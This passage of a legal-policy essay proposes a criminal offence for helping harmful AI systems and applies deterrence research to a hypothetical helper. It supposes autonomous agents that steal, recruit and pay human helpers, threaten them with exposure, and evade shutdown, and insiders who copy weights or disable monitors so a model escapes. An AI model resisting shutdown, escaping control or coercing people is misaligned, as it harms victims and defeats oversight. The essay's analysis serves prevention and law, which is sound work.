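The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already obliges its members to punish people who intentionally aid hacking. But members are probably still free to say that software commits no offence when it hacks, so a person who helps it has aided no offence. A short addition to the convention could settle this without touching the much larger dispute about who may build advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a full treaty on that larger subject, and concedes that the treaty would give up America's technological lead and that its inspections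 might leak sensitive information. A promise to prosecute or extradite people like Dana would require a government to give up much less, so more governments might make it.

### A sample clause

The following illustrative text assumes that the legislature has attached a list of serious offences, including hacking, fraud, violence and crimes involving weapons of mass destruction.

> **Helping a harmful AI system (illustration)**
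>
> 1. A person commits an offence by giving an AI system money, computing power, access to a computer or account, labour or concealment, knowing or believing that this will help the system to:
>    - (a) do something that would be a listed offence if a person did it with the guilty mind the offence requires; or
>    - (b) avoid shutdown by someone who has legal authority to shut it down and is trying to do so.
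> 2. For paragraph 1(a), it does not matter whether the system does the act, whether a human directed the system, or whether the defendant thought the system was human.
> 3. A person does not commit the offence by:
>    - (a) studying or testing the system in a controlled environment, with the permission of the owners of the computers involved;
>    - (b) doing what the police have asked in order to trace or contain the system; or
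>    - (c) expressing an opinion, giving legal advice, or asking a court, legislature or company to let the system keep running.
> 4. The maximum sentence is half the maximum for the listed offence, or 15 years if that offence carries a life sentence. If only paragraph 1(b) applies, the maximum is five years.
> 5. Unless someone has died, a court may not imprison a person who reports the help before learning of an investigation, stops helping and gives up any payment.
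> 6. The offence covers help given in this country, help given abroad by its citizens, and help with acts against victims in this country.

**Dana** is guilty under paragraph 1(a) if she rents the servers knowing that the agent will use them for more break-ins. It makes no difference whether she is paid, acts from pity or believes in freedom for AI, or whether she pays for the servers from her salary. If she thinks the agent only needs somewhere to run, she is not guilty unless she also knows that someone with authority is trying to shut it down.

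The clause works less well for the $400,000. Converting it after the theft doesn't help the agent steal it, so Dana would be guilty under the clause only if she knew that the agent would spend the dollars on further crimes. Amending the laundering statutes would be simpler, so that money counts as the proceeds of crime if an AI system obtained it by an act that would have been a crime if a person had done it.

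A safety researcher who runs a copy of the same agent on an isolated computer in her laboratory is protected by paragraph 3(a). Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as Reason describes it, she would possess a system with a forbidden trait, and her good reasons might not be a defence unless the Act has an exemption.

Her position changes if she answers the live agent's advertisement, pretends to be a willing helper and sends it $50 to see where the money goes. The internet is not a controlled environment, and if she believes the agent will spend the money on a break-in, she has committed the offence. That may be the right result, since a thief could also claim to be doing research. If the police have asked her to do it, paragraph 3(b) protects her.

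Researchers also lose control of experiments, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, when its test stopped being a controlled environment in any ordinary sense. But staff who did not know the agents would get out would not be guilty, because they did not believe they were helping the agents attack anyone. The clause would leave careless testing to civil law and rules for companies, as Lieu does.

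A cloud provider may know that a few of its 50,000 customers are probably AI agents committing crimes. This is not enough, because the clause requires the provider to know that its service would help a particular system. Suppose a victim sends the provider logs that trace a break-in to one of its servers. An unchecked complaint proves little, since rivals sometimes send false ones. But if the provider's security team confirms the complaint and a manager keeps the account because it pays on time, the provider has the required knowledge. A drafter might add a short grace period so that engineers can save the evidence before they close the account. A civil fine seems a better remedy than a criminal trial for providers that are only slow to act.

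**An online advocate for AI rights** can publish essays calling the agent a prisoner and its developer a jailer, and can ask a judge to stop the shutdown. Without paragraph 3(c), a lawyer who filed that request might be guilty of helping the agent avoid shutdown, which would be absurd. In the United States, the First Amendment would protect much of this anyway. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that a state may punish a person for advocating lawbreaking only if he means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

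The advocate loses this protection when he does more than talk. If he collects $3,000 from his readers and rents a server to hide the agent from its developer, he has given it computing power and concealment. If he sends the $3,000 to the agent for "living costs", the prosecutor must prove that he knew or believed the money would help with a crime or an escape. The ban on supporting designated organizations would not require that proof. The clause is therefore more lenient towards gullible donors, but some helpers will falsely claim that they were deceived.

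A laboratory insider who copies a model's weights to an outside server so that the model will survive its planned shutdown is guilty under paragraph 1(b). Unlike a charge of stealing trade secrets, this charge does not require an economic benefit. An employee who switches off a monitoring tool so that an agent can escape has given it concealment. An employee who sends the logs of a dangerous experiment to a regulator has not helped the agent, so the clause does not give the company a new way to act against whistleblowers.

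The clause may miss an insider who only tells the model when the shutdown will happen, because information is not on the list and calling a one-line message "labour" would stretch the word's meaning. A legislature could add confidential information, but only for people who have it because of their job. If the offence covered all useful information, anyone who answered an agent's questions might risk prosecution.

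## When the threat of punishment changes a helper's choice

The sample clause would expose Dana to years in prison, but the threat would stop her only if she knows about the law and thinks the risk outweighs what the agent is paying her.

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of this kind of choice in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to get more out of it than they could by using their time and money in some other way. On this view criminals have much the same motives as everyone else, but different costs and benefits. His formula for what an offender can expect is:

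EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here *Y* is the gain from the crime, *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* is the punishment converted into money, and *U* is utility, the satisfaction a person gets from a given sum. If Dana cares only about the average result, the formula reduces to *Y* − *pf*, and she refuses when the expected punishment, *pf*, is larger than her gain.

### Pricing a prison sentence

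Becker puts a dollar cost on a prison term by adding lost earnings to the value of lost freedom, and giving less weight to later years. Suppose Dana, who is helping for pay and stands to gain $60,000, counts a year in prison as an $80,000 loss and discounts later years at 10% a year. The second year then counts as a loss of about $73,000, and the twentieth about $13,000. A 5-year sentence costs her about $334,000 in total, and a 20-year sentence about $749,000.

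| Chance of punishment | Sentence | Expected cost | Does it outweigh $60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 years | $17,000 | No |
| 5% | 20 years | $37,000 | No |
| 5% | Never ends | $44,000 | No |
| 20% | 5 years | $67,000 | Yes |

Quadrupling the sentence makes the threat of punishment count about twice as much in Dana's decision, because she gives so little weight to the later years. The threat counts four times as much if the chance of punishment is quadrupled instead, which is enough to deter her. A 5-year sentence deters her only if that chance is above about 18%. If the chance is 5%, no sentence would be long enough to deter her.

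These figures are invented and leave out a lot. Dana might feel guilty, or be willing to give up far more than $80,000 to avoid a year in prison. A court would probably confiscate her $60,000, but at a 5% risk that adds only $3,000 to the expected cost. A conviction could also end her career. If she were a nurse who would lose $900,000 in future earnings, the same 5% risk would add $45,000, and the 5-year sentence would be enough to deter her. An agent would therefore have more success recruiting people who would lose less from a conviction.

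The example also assumes that Dana is neutral about risk. In Becker's model, raising *p* by some percentage deters more than raising *f* by the same percentage only if offenders like taking risks. Certainty still matters more than sentence length for Dana, because quadrupling the years in her sentence multiplies *f* by only about 2.2.

Becker also suggests that governments have often preferred severe punishment because catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries, which creates steady political pressure to spend less on them and make up for it with harsher sentences. Harsher sentences are also easy to legislate, since a legislature can raise a maximum from 5 years to 20 by changing one word.

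### The evidence on certainty and severity

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews the research on actual offenders and finds much better evidence for certainty than for severity. Some of the best studies of severity look at points where the penalty jumps:

- **California's "three strikes" law** threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared them with people whom prosecutors had also tried for a second serious crime, but whom the courts had convicted of something lesser. Arrests were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence.
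- **Project Exile**, in Richmond, Virginia, moved gun cases against people with criminal records to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect.
- **Turning 18** in Florida moves a defendant from the juvenile courts to the harsher adult ones. Lee and McCrary found only a tiny drop in offending at that birthday, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

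Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people, perhaps none. But in a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay.

Most of the evidence that more certain punishment deters crime comes from policing. When the number of police around the National Mall in Washington, D.C. rose by perhaps 50% during terrorism alerts, crime there fell. In Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd doubled patrols at randomly chosen high-crime places, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

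But a patrol car can't interrupt Dana's crime. Nagin describes how street robbery rose sharply after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, while fraud was less affected. He thinks police deter mainly as *sentinels*, whose visible presence leads people to decide against a crime, and he finds little evidence that better investigation afterwards has the same effect. In Dana's case, the closest equivalent to a sentinel is probably the cryptocurrency exchange that asks for her passport and asks where the coins came from.

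Nagin also points out that the chance of punishment depends on several separate chances: that the police catch the offender, prosecutors charge her, a court convicts her, and the judge imposes a real penalty. Almost all the evidence concerns the chance of getting caught. This counts against relying on a new offence, because a statute like the sample clause would mainly raise the chance of conviction. If the police would catch one helper in ten, and the new law raised the conviction rate among those from 50% to 90%, Dana's overall risk would go from 5% to 9%. The expected cost of a 5-year sentence would be $30,000, still only half of what she earns.

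Her turning point of 18% is hard to reach even for ordinary crime. According to Arnold Ventures' January 2026 policy brief *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, American police often solve fewer than 15% of property crimes. Dana may be easier to catch, though, because she leaves more of a trail than most thieves.

Some criminologists think the field has settled on certainty too quickly. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) argue that it remains unclear when legal punishment deters at all, because every punishment involves certainty, severity and speed, but most studies examine only one of them. Their objection fits Becker's formula, which multiplies *p* by *f*, so even certain punishment deters nobody if its severity is zero. But the objection doesn't support very long sentences, since Mears and Stafford expect extra severity to achieve little when certainty is low.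 They also stress that people learn from escaping punishment. If Dana converts $20,000 a month for the agent and nothing happens, by the sixth month she may think the risk is close to zero.

The most encouraging recent results come from *focused deterrence*, in which the authorities combine enforcement with social services and community action, often aimed at particular gangs or repeat offenders. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, pooled 50 controlled evaluations and found 23% less crime in the treated groups. In the nine randomised experiments, which are more reliable, the reduction was 16%. The police can't yet try this with people who might help autonomous AI systems, because they don't know who the likely helpers are.

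### Warnings and takedowns online

Studies of computer crime are closer to Dana's situation. *Restrictive deterrence* means an offender carries on but does less, or stops sooner. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) describes two experiments, the second covering 3,768 intrusions, in which some intruders saw a warning on the computer they had entered. The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. It had less effect on the length of repeated intrusions on computers with more bandwidth, which may be worth more to an intruder.

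Those people had already broken in when they saw the warning. Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reach potential offenders earlier. From December 2017 to June 2018, it paid Google to show an advertisement to young people in the UK who searched for *booters*, websites that take a target offline by flooding it with traffic for a fee, often $10 to $20 a month. The advertisement warned them that the attacks were illegal.

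Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, compared attacks on British and American targets, which had been rising together in 2017. During the British advertising campaign, attacks on American targets rose faster than before, while attacks on British targets stopped rising. This is good evidence for such a cheap measure, though it rests on one pair of countries and assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country. Collier and colleagues called the reduction lasting, but their data show a large spike in attacks on British targets in August. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped, and that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results.

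Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases. Attacks fell by about 24% for three weeks after a British court gave a teenager a suspended sentence over a booter called vDOS. Fear of a long prison term is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

Taking booters offline had larger effects. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two service providers for *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), and also found only a temporary reduction. Police seized 49 more domains in December 2022. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20% to 40%, for six weeks at most, and some of that may have been the usual Christmas dip. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

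Attitudes changed more than behaviour did. In later forum discussions, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest and much less belief that booters were legal or that the police ignored them. Some operators gave up, including one who soon advertised for freelance programming work. But the number of attacks recovered, perhaps because customers found new suppliers. An AI agent that loses one helper can likewise look for another.

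### Whether a helper knows the risk

Many booter customers wrongly believed they were doing nothing illegal. Dana could easily make the same mistake about a new offence of helping AI systems, especially if she asks the agent whether helping it is legal. A law she has never heard of can't deter her. If she looked for news of prosecutions, she would probably find none and conclude that people in her position get away with it.

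The British advertisements reached people who were searching for a booter. An agent may write to Dana first, so she may never make a search that the police could advertise against. A warning would have to appear somewhere she goes later, such as a site where agents hire people, the order form for a server, or an exchange's identity check. The exchange could ask whether she is acting for an AI system and tell her that helping one commit crimes is an offence. If she lies, her answer is evidence of what she knew.

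The wording of a warning could matter too. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested warning messages on the dark web, which can only be reached with special software. The share of users who clicked through to sources of help rose from 8.73% to 15.67% during the campaign, and a message about harm worked best. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than giving up a crime, but the result suggests that a warning to Dana should mention the companies that lost their money as well as the punishment.

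### Promises and threats from the agent

An agent can also change Dana's estimate of her risk of punishment. If it promises to route her messages through other countries and erase the records, and her estimate drops from 5% to 1%, the expected cost of a 5-year sentence falls to about $3,300. She can do little to check the promise, and the agent has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

The promise is also weakest where it matters most, because the agent needs Dana for her real name and passport and cannot hide her from the exchange and the bank that hold copies. It could much better protect a helper who only gives advice over an encrypted channel. Investigators who want to raise the risk for people like Dana should therefore probably start with the exchanges.

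A threat to send Dana's messages to the police works differently because it raises the cost of stopping. If she thinks a report to the police has an even chance of leading to a conviction and a 5-year sentence, quitting has an expected cost of about $167,000. With a 20-year sentence, the expected cost is $375,000, so the harsher law makes the agent's threat more powerful. She usually could not claim duress as a defence, because it requires a threat of death or serious injury.

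### Paying for confessions with leniency

The leniency in the sample clause would weaken that hold, but by itself it would not bring many paid helpers forward. To qualify, Dana would have to give up $60,000 for certain, while staying quiet at a 5% risk would cost her about $20,000 on average, even with confiscation included. She would need a reason to think the risk is higher before it made financial sense to come forward.

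The possibility that another helper will confess can add enough risk to deter someone. Suppose Dana knows that Marcus, who opens the bank accounts, could escape prison by confessing, and thinks there is a 15% chance that he will. That raises her risk of punishment from 5% to about 19%, and the expected cost of a 5-year sentence to $64,000. This is enough to deter her from joining, even without more detectives. If she has already joined, she has a reason to confess before Marcus does.

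The best evidence that this works comes from price-fixing cases. In 1993, the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company in a cartel to confess before an investigation began. Applications rose from roughly one a year to more than one a month. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller estimated that the change raised the rate at which authorities detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which companies formed them by 59%. The second figure depends heavily on his model, because nobody can count undetected cartels.

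Some defendants in computer-crime cases have made a looser version of the same bargain. Three men who wrote and used Mirai, software behind some of the largest attacks of 2016, received probation and community service in 2018, partly because they had helped investigators identify other suspects. But they cooperated after the police had found them, and they could not be sure what sentence a judge would give them in return.

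Helpers of an AI agent may be harder to turn against one another than companies in a cartel. Companies that fix prices have to know who the others are, but an agent can keep its helpers from learning about one another. If Dana has never heard of Marcus, she won't fear that he will confess, and she can't name him. She could still give the police the agent's cryptocurrency addresses and the location of its servers, which might lead them to him. If they seized a copy of the agent with its messages intact, they could find every helper. The agent would be safer if it deleted those messages, but then it would have nothing to threaten Dana with.

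## Sympathetic and ideologically committed helpers

In two of the three versions of Dana's case, she helps the agent without pay, in one because she pities it and in the other because she believes that AI systems have a right to be free. The threat of prison could deter her more easily in these versions than when she is paid $60,000, because she has less to gain. She could also be harder to deter, because she does not weigh what she is doing against what she might personally gain or lose.

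### How many people sympathise with AI systems

Most people doubt that today's AI systems can feel anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. Respondents estimated how likely it was that some AI system already had *subjective experience*, meaning it could perceive things or feel pleasure and pain. The median estimate was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers, rising to 60% and 70% for 2100.

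The average answers for 2024 were higher, at about 16% and 12%, because some people in each group gave much higher figures. That minority matters more here than the typical respondent, because an agent that can write to thousands of strangers needs only a few to help. The survey is also two and a half years old. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, expects that public scepticism may weaken as people form emotional bonds with AI systems designed to meet social needs.

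People who think an AI system can feel don't necessarily think that anyone should help it escape. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents what rights a system should have if they were confident that it had subjective experience. 49% of the public and 35% of AI researchers agreed that it should have "computing rights", such as maintenance and access to energy, which are similar to what Dana's servers provide. Computing rights, autonomy and the vote were among the least popular rights on the list, and strong majorities of both groups said that such a system should be accountable for its actions. A person could therefore support some rights for AI and still want the police to stop an agent that steals.

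Some users are attached to particular chatbots. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, and so many users protested that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The protests are weak evidence about users' willingness to break the law, because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers and users had no practical way to keep it running themselves. There are also small campaign groups, such as the United Foundation of AI Rights, which counts chatbots among its members and opposes deleting them.

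Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, took a larger personal risk in 2022 when he said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and published his conversations with it. Google suspended him and then dismissed him for breaching its confidentiality rules. Although he argued the model's case, he did not try to smuggle it out of the company.

No survey appears to have measured how many people would commit a crime for an AI system. Such a survey would probably overstate the number, since far more people would tell a pollster that they would hide a fugitive than would actually do it. The best available evidence comes from people who broke the law for other causes.

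### Activists who act for animals and forests

Animal-rights and environmental activists may be the closest comparison. They act for beings that have few legal rights, and most of their crimes are against property. For a doctoral dissertation, *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, Carson (2010) collected 1,056 incidents in the United States from 1970 to 2007. Almost 70% involved damage, but only one was fatal.

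A later article, *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups* (Carson, 2014), used 1,068 incidents to test whether four federal laws had deterred these groups. The method estimates the *hazard* of another attack, roughly the chance that the next one happens on a given day if it hasn't happened already. A lower hazard means longer gaps between attacks.

| Law | Change in the hazard of another attack |
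|---|---|
| Tree-spiking clause of the Anti-Drug Abuse Act (1988) | Down 11% overall and 15% for purely environmental attacks, but up for attacks that were terrorist, caused damage or concerned animals |
| Animal Enterprise Protection Act (1992) | No significant effect |
| Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act (1996) | No significant effect |
| Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act (2006) | Down 47% overall, 42% for attacks causing damage and 52% for purely animal-related attacks |

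The fall after the 2006 law is large, but the law may not have caused all of it. Earlier that year, federal prosecutors charged members of a group behind a long series of arsons, in a case the FBI called Operation Backfire. Activists who stopped in 2007 may have been reacting to those arrests rather than to a new maximum sentence, because the arrests showed that the police could catch people like them.

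The results also depend on the statistical method. In the dissertation, which covered three of the laws, the hazard of an attack fell after the legislation, but a second analysis that counted attacks per month and per quarter found significant increases. The data on tree-spiking (driving metal spikes into trees to damage saws) offer little support for harsher laws, since 28 of the 31 incidents in Carson's data came after Congress had made it a specific crime. In *A Comprehensive Application of Rational Choice Theory*, Carson, Dugan and Yang (2019) found that incidents declined when the government raised the costs of committing them, but they also thought the activists' decisions were more complex than they had expected.

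Carson interviewed 25 activists for the dissertation, and many said that the law affected what they did. Several worried more about a criminal record than about jail. One did not want to risk medical school, and another disliked fur but would never chain herself to a fur company's door, because an arrest could make it harder to find work. Carson warns that the interviewees may not represent the radical end of the movement. One interviewee described members of another organization who wore going to jail "as a badge of honor".

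Many of the activists also thought that violence was wrong, or that it would make the cause look crazy. In 1987 a tree spike badly injured George Alexander, a sawmill worker, and the environmental campaigner Judi Bari later led a movement that publicly renounced tree spiking. Advocates of AI rights might similarly disown a helper if an agent she supported attacked a hospital. But Carson found no significant fall in the movement's crimes after Alexander's injury, so disapproval from respectable campaigners may do little to restrain the people most willing to break the law.

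If the comparison with animal rights activism holds, a criminal record would worry most people who sympathise with AI systems. But an AI agent, unlike a laboratory monkey, can recruit its own helpers. It can appeal to each sympathiser personally, for example by asking her to rent a server, answer her doubts, and keep asking.

### Values that people refuse to trade

The cost-benefit model assumes that anyone will give up a goal if the incentive is large enough. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this is true of *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for any material benefit.

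The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about their reactions to imaginary peace deals. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals. Some, whom the researchers called *moral absolutists*, said they would reject the compromise however much their people gained. The absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

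Each person saw one of three kinds of deal, chosen at random. Some settlers saw a deal in which Israel would give up 99% of the land in return for peace. Others saw the same deal with an added American payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third kind, the Palestinians would give up something sacred to them, their claim to return to their former homes in Israel.

Adding money reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased anger and support for violence among absolutists. The symbolic concession reduced both among absolutists. When Israel offered one to the absolutist students, the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly halved.

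Ginges and colleagues conclude that using incentives or disincentives to settle such disputes can backfire. Their experiments better support the claim about incentives, because they offered money and peace but threatened nobody. They also measured what people said about hypothetical deals, and a person who reports outrage in a survey may still obey a law. The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* describes a 2010 study that comes closer to testing punishment. Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred were more violently opposed to giving it up when the deal included economic aid or an easing of sanctions.

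This is a problem for the sample clause's offer of leniency to helpers who come forward early. Dana may find the offer attractive if she is helping for pay, but if she believes in freedom for AI, she may see it as a request to betray a prisoner and become more determined to protect the system. In that case, a concession about the AI system itself might work better. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of models it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. A sympathiser who knows that a retired model still exists has less reason to steal a copy, although the promise would not satisfy someone who thinks the model should be running.

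No one knows how many people hold AI freedom as a sacred value. Few are likely to hold it the way a refugee holds the right to return home, because the idea is too new for most people to have grown up with it.

### When punishment leads to more crime

Punishing people who act for a cause can also produce a *backlash*, increasing the conduct it was meant to reduce. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, compared this idea with deterrence. Using data from 1969 to 1992, they estimated how the risk of new attacks changed after each of six prominent British measures against violence by Irish republicans.

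Three of the measures were followed by a higher risk of attack. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, these were:

- *internment*, in which the authorities detained nearly 2,000 suspects
- a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals rather than political prisoners, while giving the local police responsibility for security
- the shooting of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar.

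Two other measures had no apparent effect. Only Operation Motorman, in which the army deployed more than 30,000 troops, was followed by fewer attacks. The troops may have prevented attacks by physically obstructing attackers as well as by deterring them.

Internment fits the idea that only unfair punishment provokes people, because the authorities locked up suspects without trial, and some had nothing to do with the IRA. The change in prisoners' status fits less well, since it applied to people whom courts had convicted. Republican prisoners refused to accept that they were ordinary criminals, and ten of them starved themselves to death in 1981. But the study treats that change and the new role for the local police as one measure, so its results cannot show which of them mattered.

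The comparison with AI is distant. The IRA was an armed organization that drew on generations of grievance, and people who saw the army take away a neighbour or a brother could join it. Dana's neighbours probably don't care about her agent, and she may never have met another helper. A backlash over AI would have to come from people who feel connected online, such as users attached to the same chatbot. The agent could also provoke one by writing to thousands of sympathisers about Dana's arrest.

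### Courting arrest for Palestine Action

A recent British case shows how many people may volunteer for arrest. The protest group Palestine Action damaged the property of arms companies, particularly the Israeli manufacturer Elbit Systems. Activists then broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and damaged two planes, according to *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court, some protesters* (Tobin, 2026). In July 2025 the government banned Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, which made it a crime to belong to the group or express support for it.

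Protesters responded by sitting in public with placards declaring their support. Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) reports that police had arrested about 4,200 people by early November 2026, according to the campaign group that organised the protests. More than 300 of those arrests were in London on a single Saturday. Lawyers gave the Supreme Court a lower figure of more than 3,000.

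The courts have disagreed about the ban:

- In February 2026 the High Court ruled that it was unlawful. The police temporarily stopped arresting people with placards, and the chief magistrate put the prosecutions on hold.
- In June the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. More than 700 people were by then facing charges, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026) reports.
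- The Supreme Court heard a further appeal on 4 and 5 November and reserved its judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Police arrested another 27 people outside the building on the first day.

Al-Monitor writes that the ban failed to quell support for the group, and the arrests support this. Holding one of these placards was not a crime before the ban, so part of the increase in crime came from the new definition. But thousands of people knew about the law and broke it in front of the police, so it did not deter them.

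The ban carries penalties of up to 14 years, but the 700 people were charged under section 13 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which has a maximum sentence of six months. Many of those arrested were pensioners. A conviction could end a young nurse's career, but it would harm a retired priest much less, and he can expect a good deal of sympathy.

The arrest figures also leave out people who stayed at home. Baroness Carr, the senior judge in the Court of Appeal, accepted that the ban would discourage some people even from lawful protests. She also reasoned that it "inhibits recruitment and fundraising", making it harder for an organisation to function. If she is right, the ban could have reduced secret help with sabotage while increasing public declarations of support, but the number of people arrested with placards does not show whether this happened.

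The protesters wanted attention, which a helper hiding an AI agent has to avoid, so the episode is poor evidence that people would secretly rent servers for an agent. It is much better evidence of what could happen if a government banned an AI system and made praising it a crime. Campaigners who would never launder money could hold up placards and wait to be arrested. The sample clause avoids this by not criminalizing expressions of opinion.

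### The jury and the sympathetic helper

Magistrates hear the placard cases without a jury. A helper who faces years in prison would normally get a jury trial, and jurors do not always convict people who broke the law out of kindness.

Scott Warren, a geography teacher in Arizona, volunteered with No More Deaths, a group that leaves water in the desert for migrants. In January 2018 border agents arrested him with two Central American men who had entered the country illegally. He had given them food, water and somewhere to sleep. Federal prosecutors charged him with harbouring the men and conspiring to transport them, and he faced up to 20 years in prison. In June 2019 the jury could not agree on a verdict, with eight of twelve jurors favouring acquittal. The prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charge and tried him again for harbouring. In November a second jury acquitted him after deliberating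 for a few hours.

Some people would call this *jury nullification*, in which jurors acquit somebody they believe to be guilty because they think the law or the punishment is unjust. But Warren's lawyers argued that he meant to relieve suffering, not to hide the men from the authorities, and the jurors may have doubted that he had the guilty mind the crime requires. Jurors don't have to give reasons, so nobody can be sure which explanation is right.

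If Dana acted from pity, her lawyer could similarly argue that she wanted to keep the agent running and had no wish to rob anyone. This is a weak legal defence if she knew what the servers were for. It might still move a juror, but probably not many, because the prosecutor could call the companies that lost $400,000. Warren's prosecutors had no such victim to call. The men he helped were also human beings in a desert, whereas most jurors probably doubt that an AI system can suffer.

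A jury would be more likely to sympathise with a lonely man who hides a copy of a companion chatbot from the company that plans to delete it. He would be guilty under the part of the sample clause that covers shutdown, even if the chatbot had never harmed anyone. Prosecutors might not want to bring such a case. If they brought it and lost, other sympathisers who read about the acquittal would conclude that they could probably get away with it too.

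### Prison as prevention and as condemnation

Even if the threat of prison doesn't deter Dana, imprisoning her stops her from renting more servers during her sentence. Criminologists call this *incapacitation*. Its value depends on how easily the agent can replace her. If she only converts cryptocurrency, the agent may find someone else who will do it for a 15% cut. A committed insider at an AI company is much harder to replace, so keeping one away from the company's computers could matter a great deal.

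But prison is not the only way to do that, and it may come too late. Once an insider has copied a model's weights to an outside server, imprisoning her does not remove the copy. Her employer can cancel her access within minutes, and a court can forbid her to work with such systems after her release. Long sentences add the most protection when a few people would otherwise commit many crimes, as the arsonists in Operation Backfire did.

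A conviction also expresses disapproval. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that this distinguishes a punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket. A law against helping harmful AI systems could show people who have not thought much about the matter that hosting a stray agent is more serious than breaking a website's terms of service. This might be useful while the conduct is new and opinions are unsettled, though the effect is hard to measure. It would also depend on people accepting the label. Many might agree that Dana helped a thief, but calling the man with the companion chatbot a terrorist would probably make him look like the victim.

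Condemnation has less effect on people who think the law itself is wrong. A helper who believes in freedom for AI may compare herself to the Americans who hid escaped slaves in defiance of the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Most people would find the comparison offensive or absurd, but if she believes it, she will see a conviction as something she shares with people she admires, and her supporters can present her as a martyr.

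Other helpers might respond to harsh sentences by becoming more secretive. They could use false names, pay in cryptocurrency and talk to the agent only through encrypted messages, which would make them harder to catch. Secrecy would also make them less useful to the agent, because they could not openly collect donations or recruit friends, and their example could not inspire others until the police found them.

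### Pity and principle compared

The Dana who pities the agent may be the easiest of the three to deter. Suppose she would give up $5,000 to spare it from being shut down. On the figures used for the paid Dana, a 5-year sentence would cost her about $334,000, so even a 1.5% chance of serving it would outweigh her pity. Deterring the paid Dana, who has $60,000 at stake, would take a chance of about 18%. Many of the activists Carson interviewed seem to have been in a similar position to the Dana who pities the agent, because they cared about their careers as well as about animals.

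The helper's pity may grow. If the agent writes to her every day for six months, thanks her for each server and tells her it is afraid, the value she places on helping it could rise from $5,000 to $50,000, and a threat that would have deterred her at the start would no longer work. A warning would therefore do the most good before she becomes attached.

A helper who acts on principle may not weigh the likely punishment against the benefits of helping at all. Ginges and Atran argue that calculations of cost and benefit do not adequately explain political violence and self-sacrifice, because some people act on principle even when their prospects are poor. If the helper is one of these people, raising the maximum sentence from 5 years to 20 will not change their mind, and the longer sentence gives their supporters more to protest about.

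But Dana may not treat her principle as absolute. In the surveys by Ginges and colleagues, more than half of the settlers opposed giving up land but did not rule it out for a large enough benefit. Dana may likewise believe that AI systems should be free and also want to keep her job. Her principle also may not require her to help this agent. If AI systems deserve the rights of persons, they presumably share the duty not to steal, and most people in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought that a conscious AI should be held accountable for its actions. An advocate she respects could make that argument more persuasively than a prosecutor could.

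If nobody can persuade a committed helper, the authorities have to make it harder for her to help. For example, an exchange that freezes stolen cryptocurrency stops her from converting it, whether or not she fears prison.
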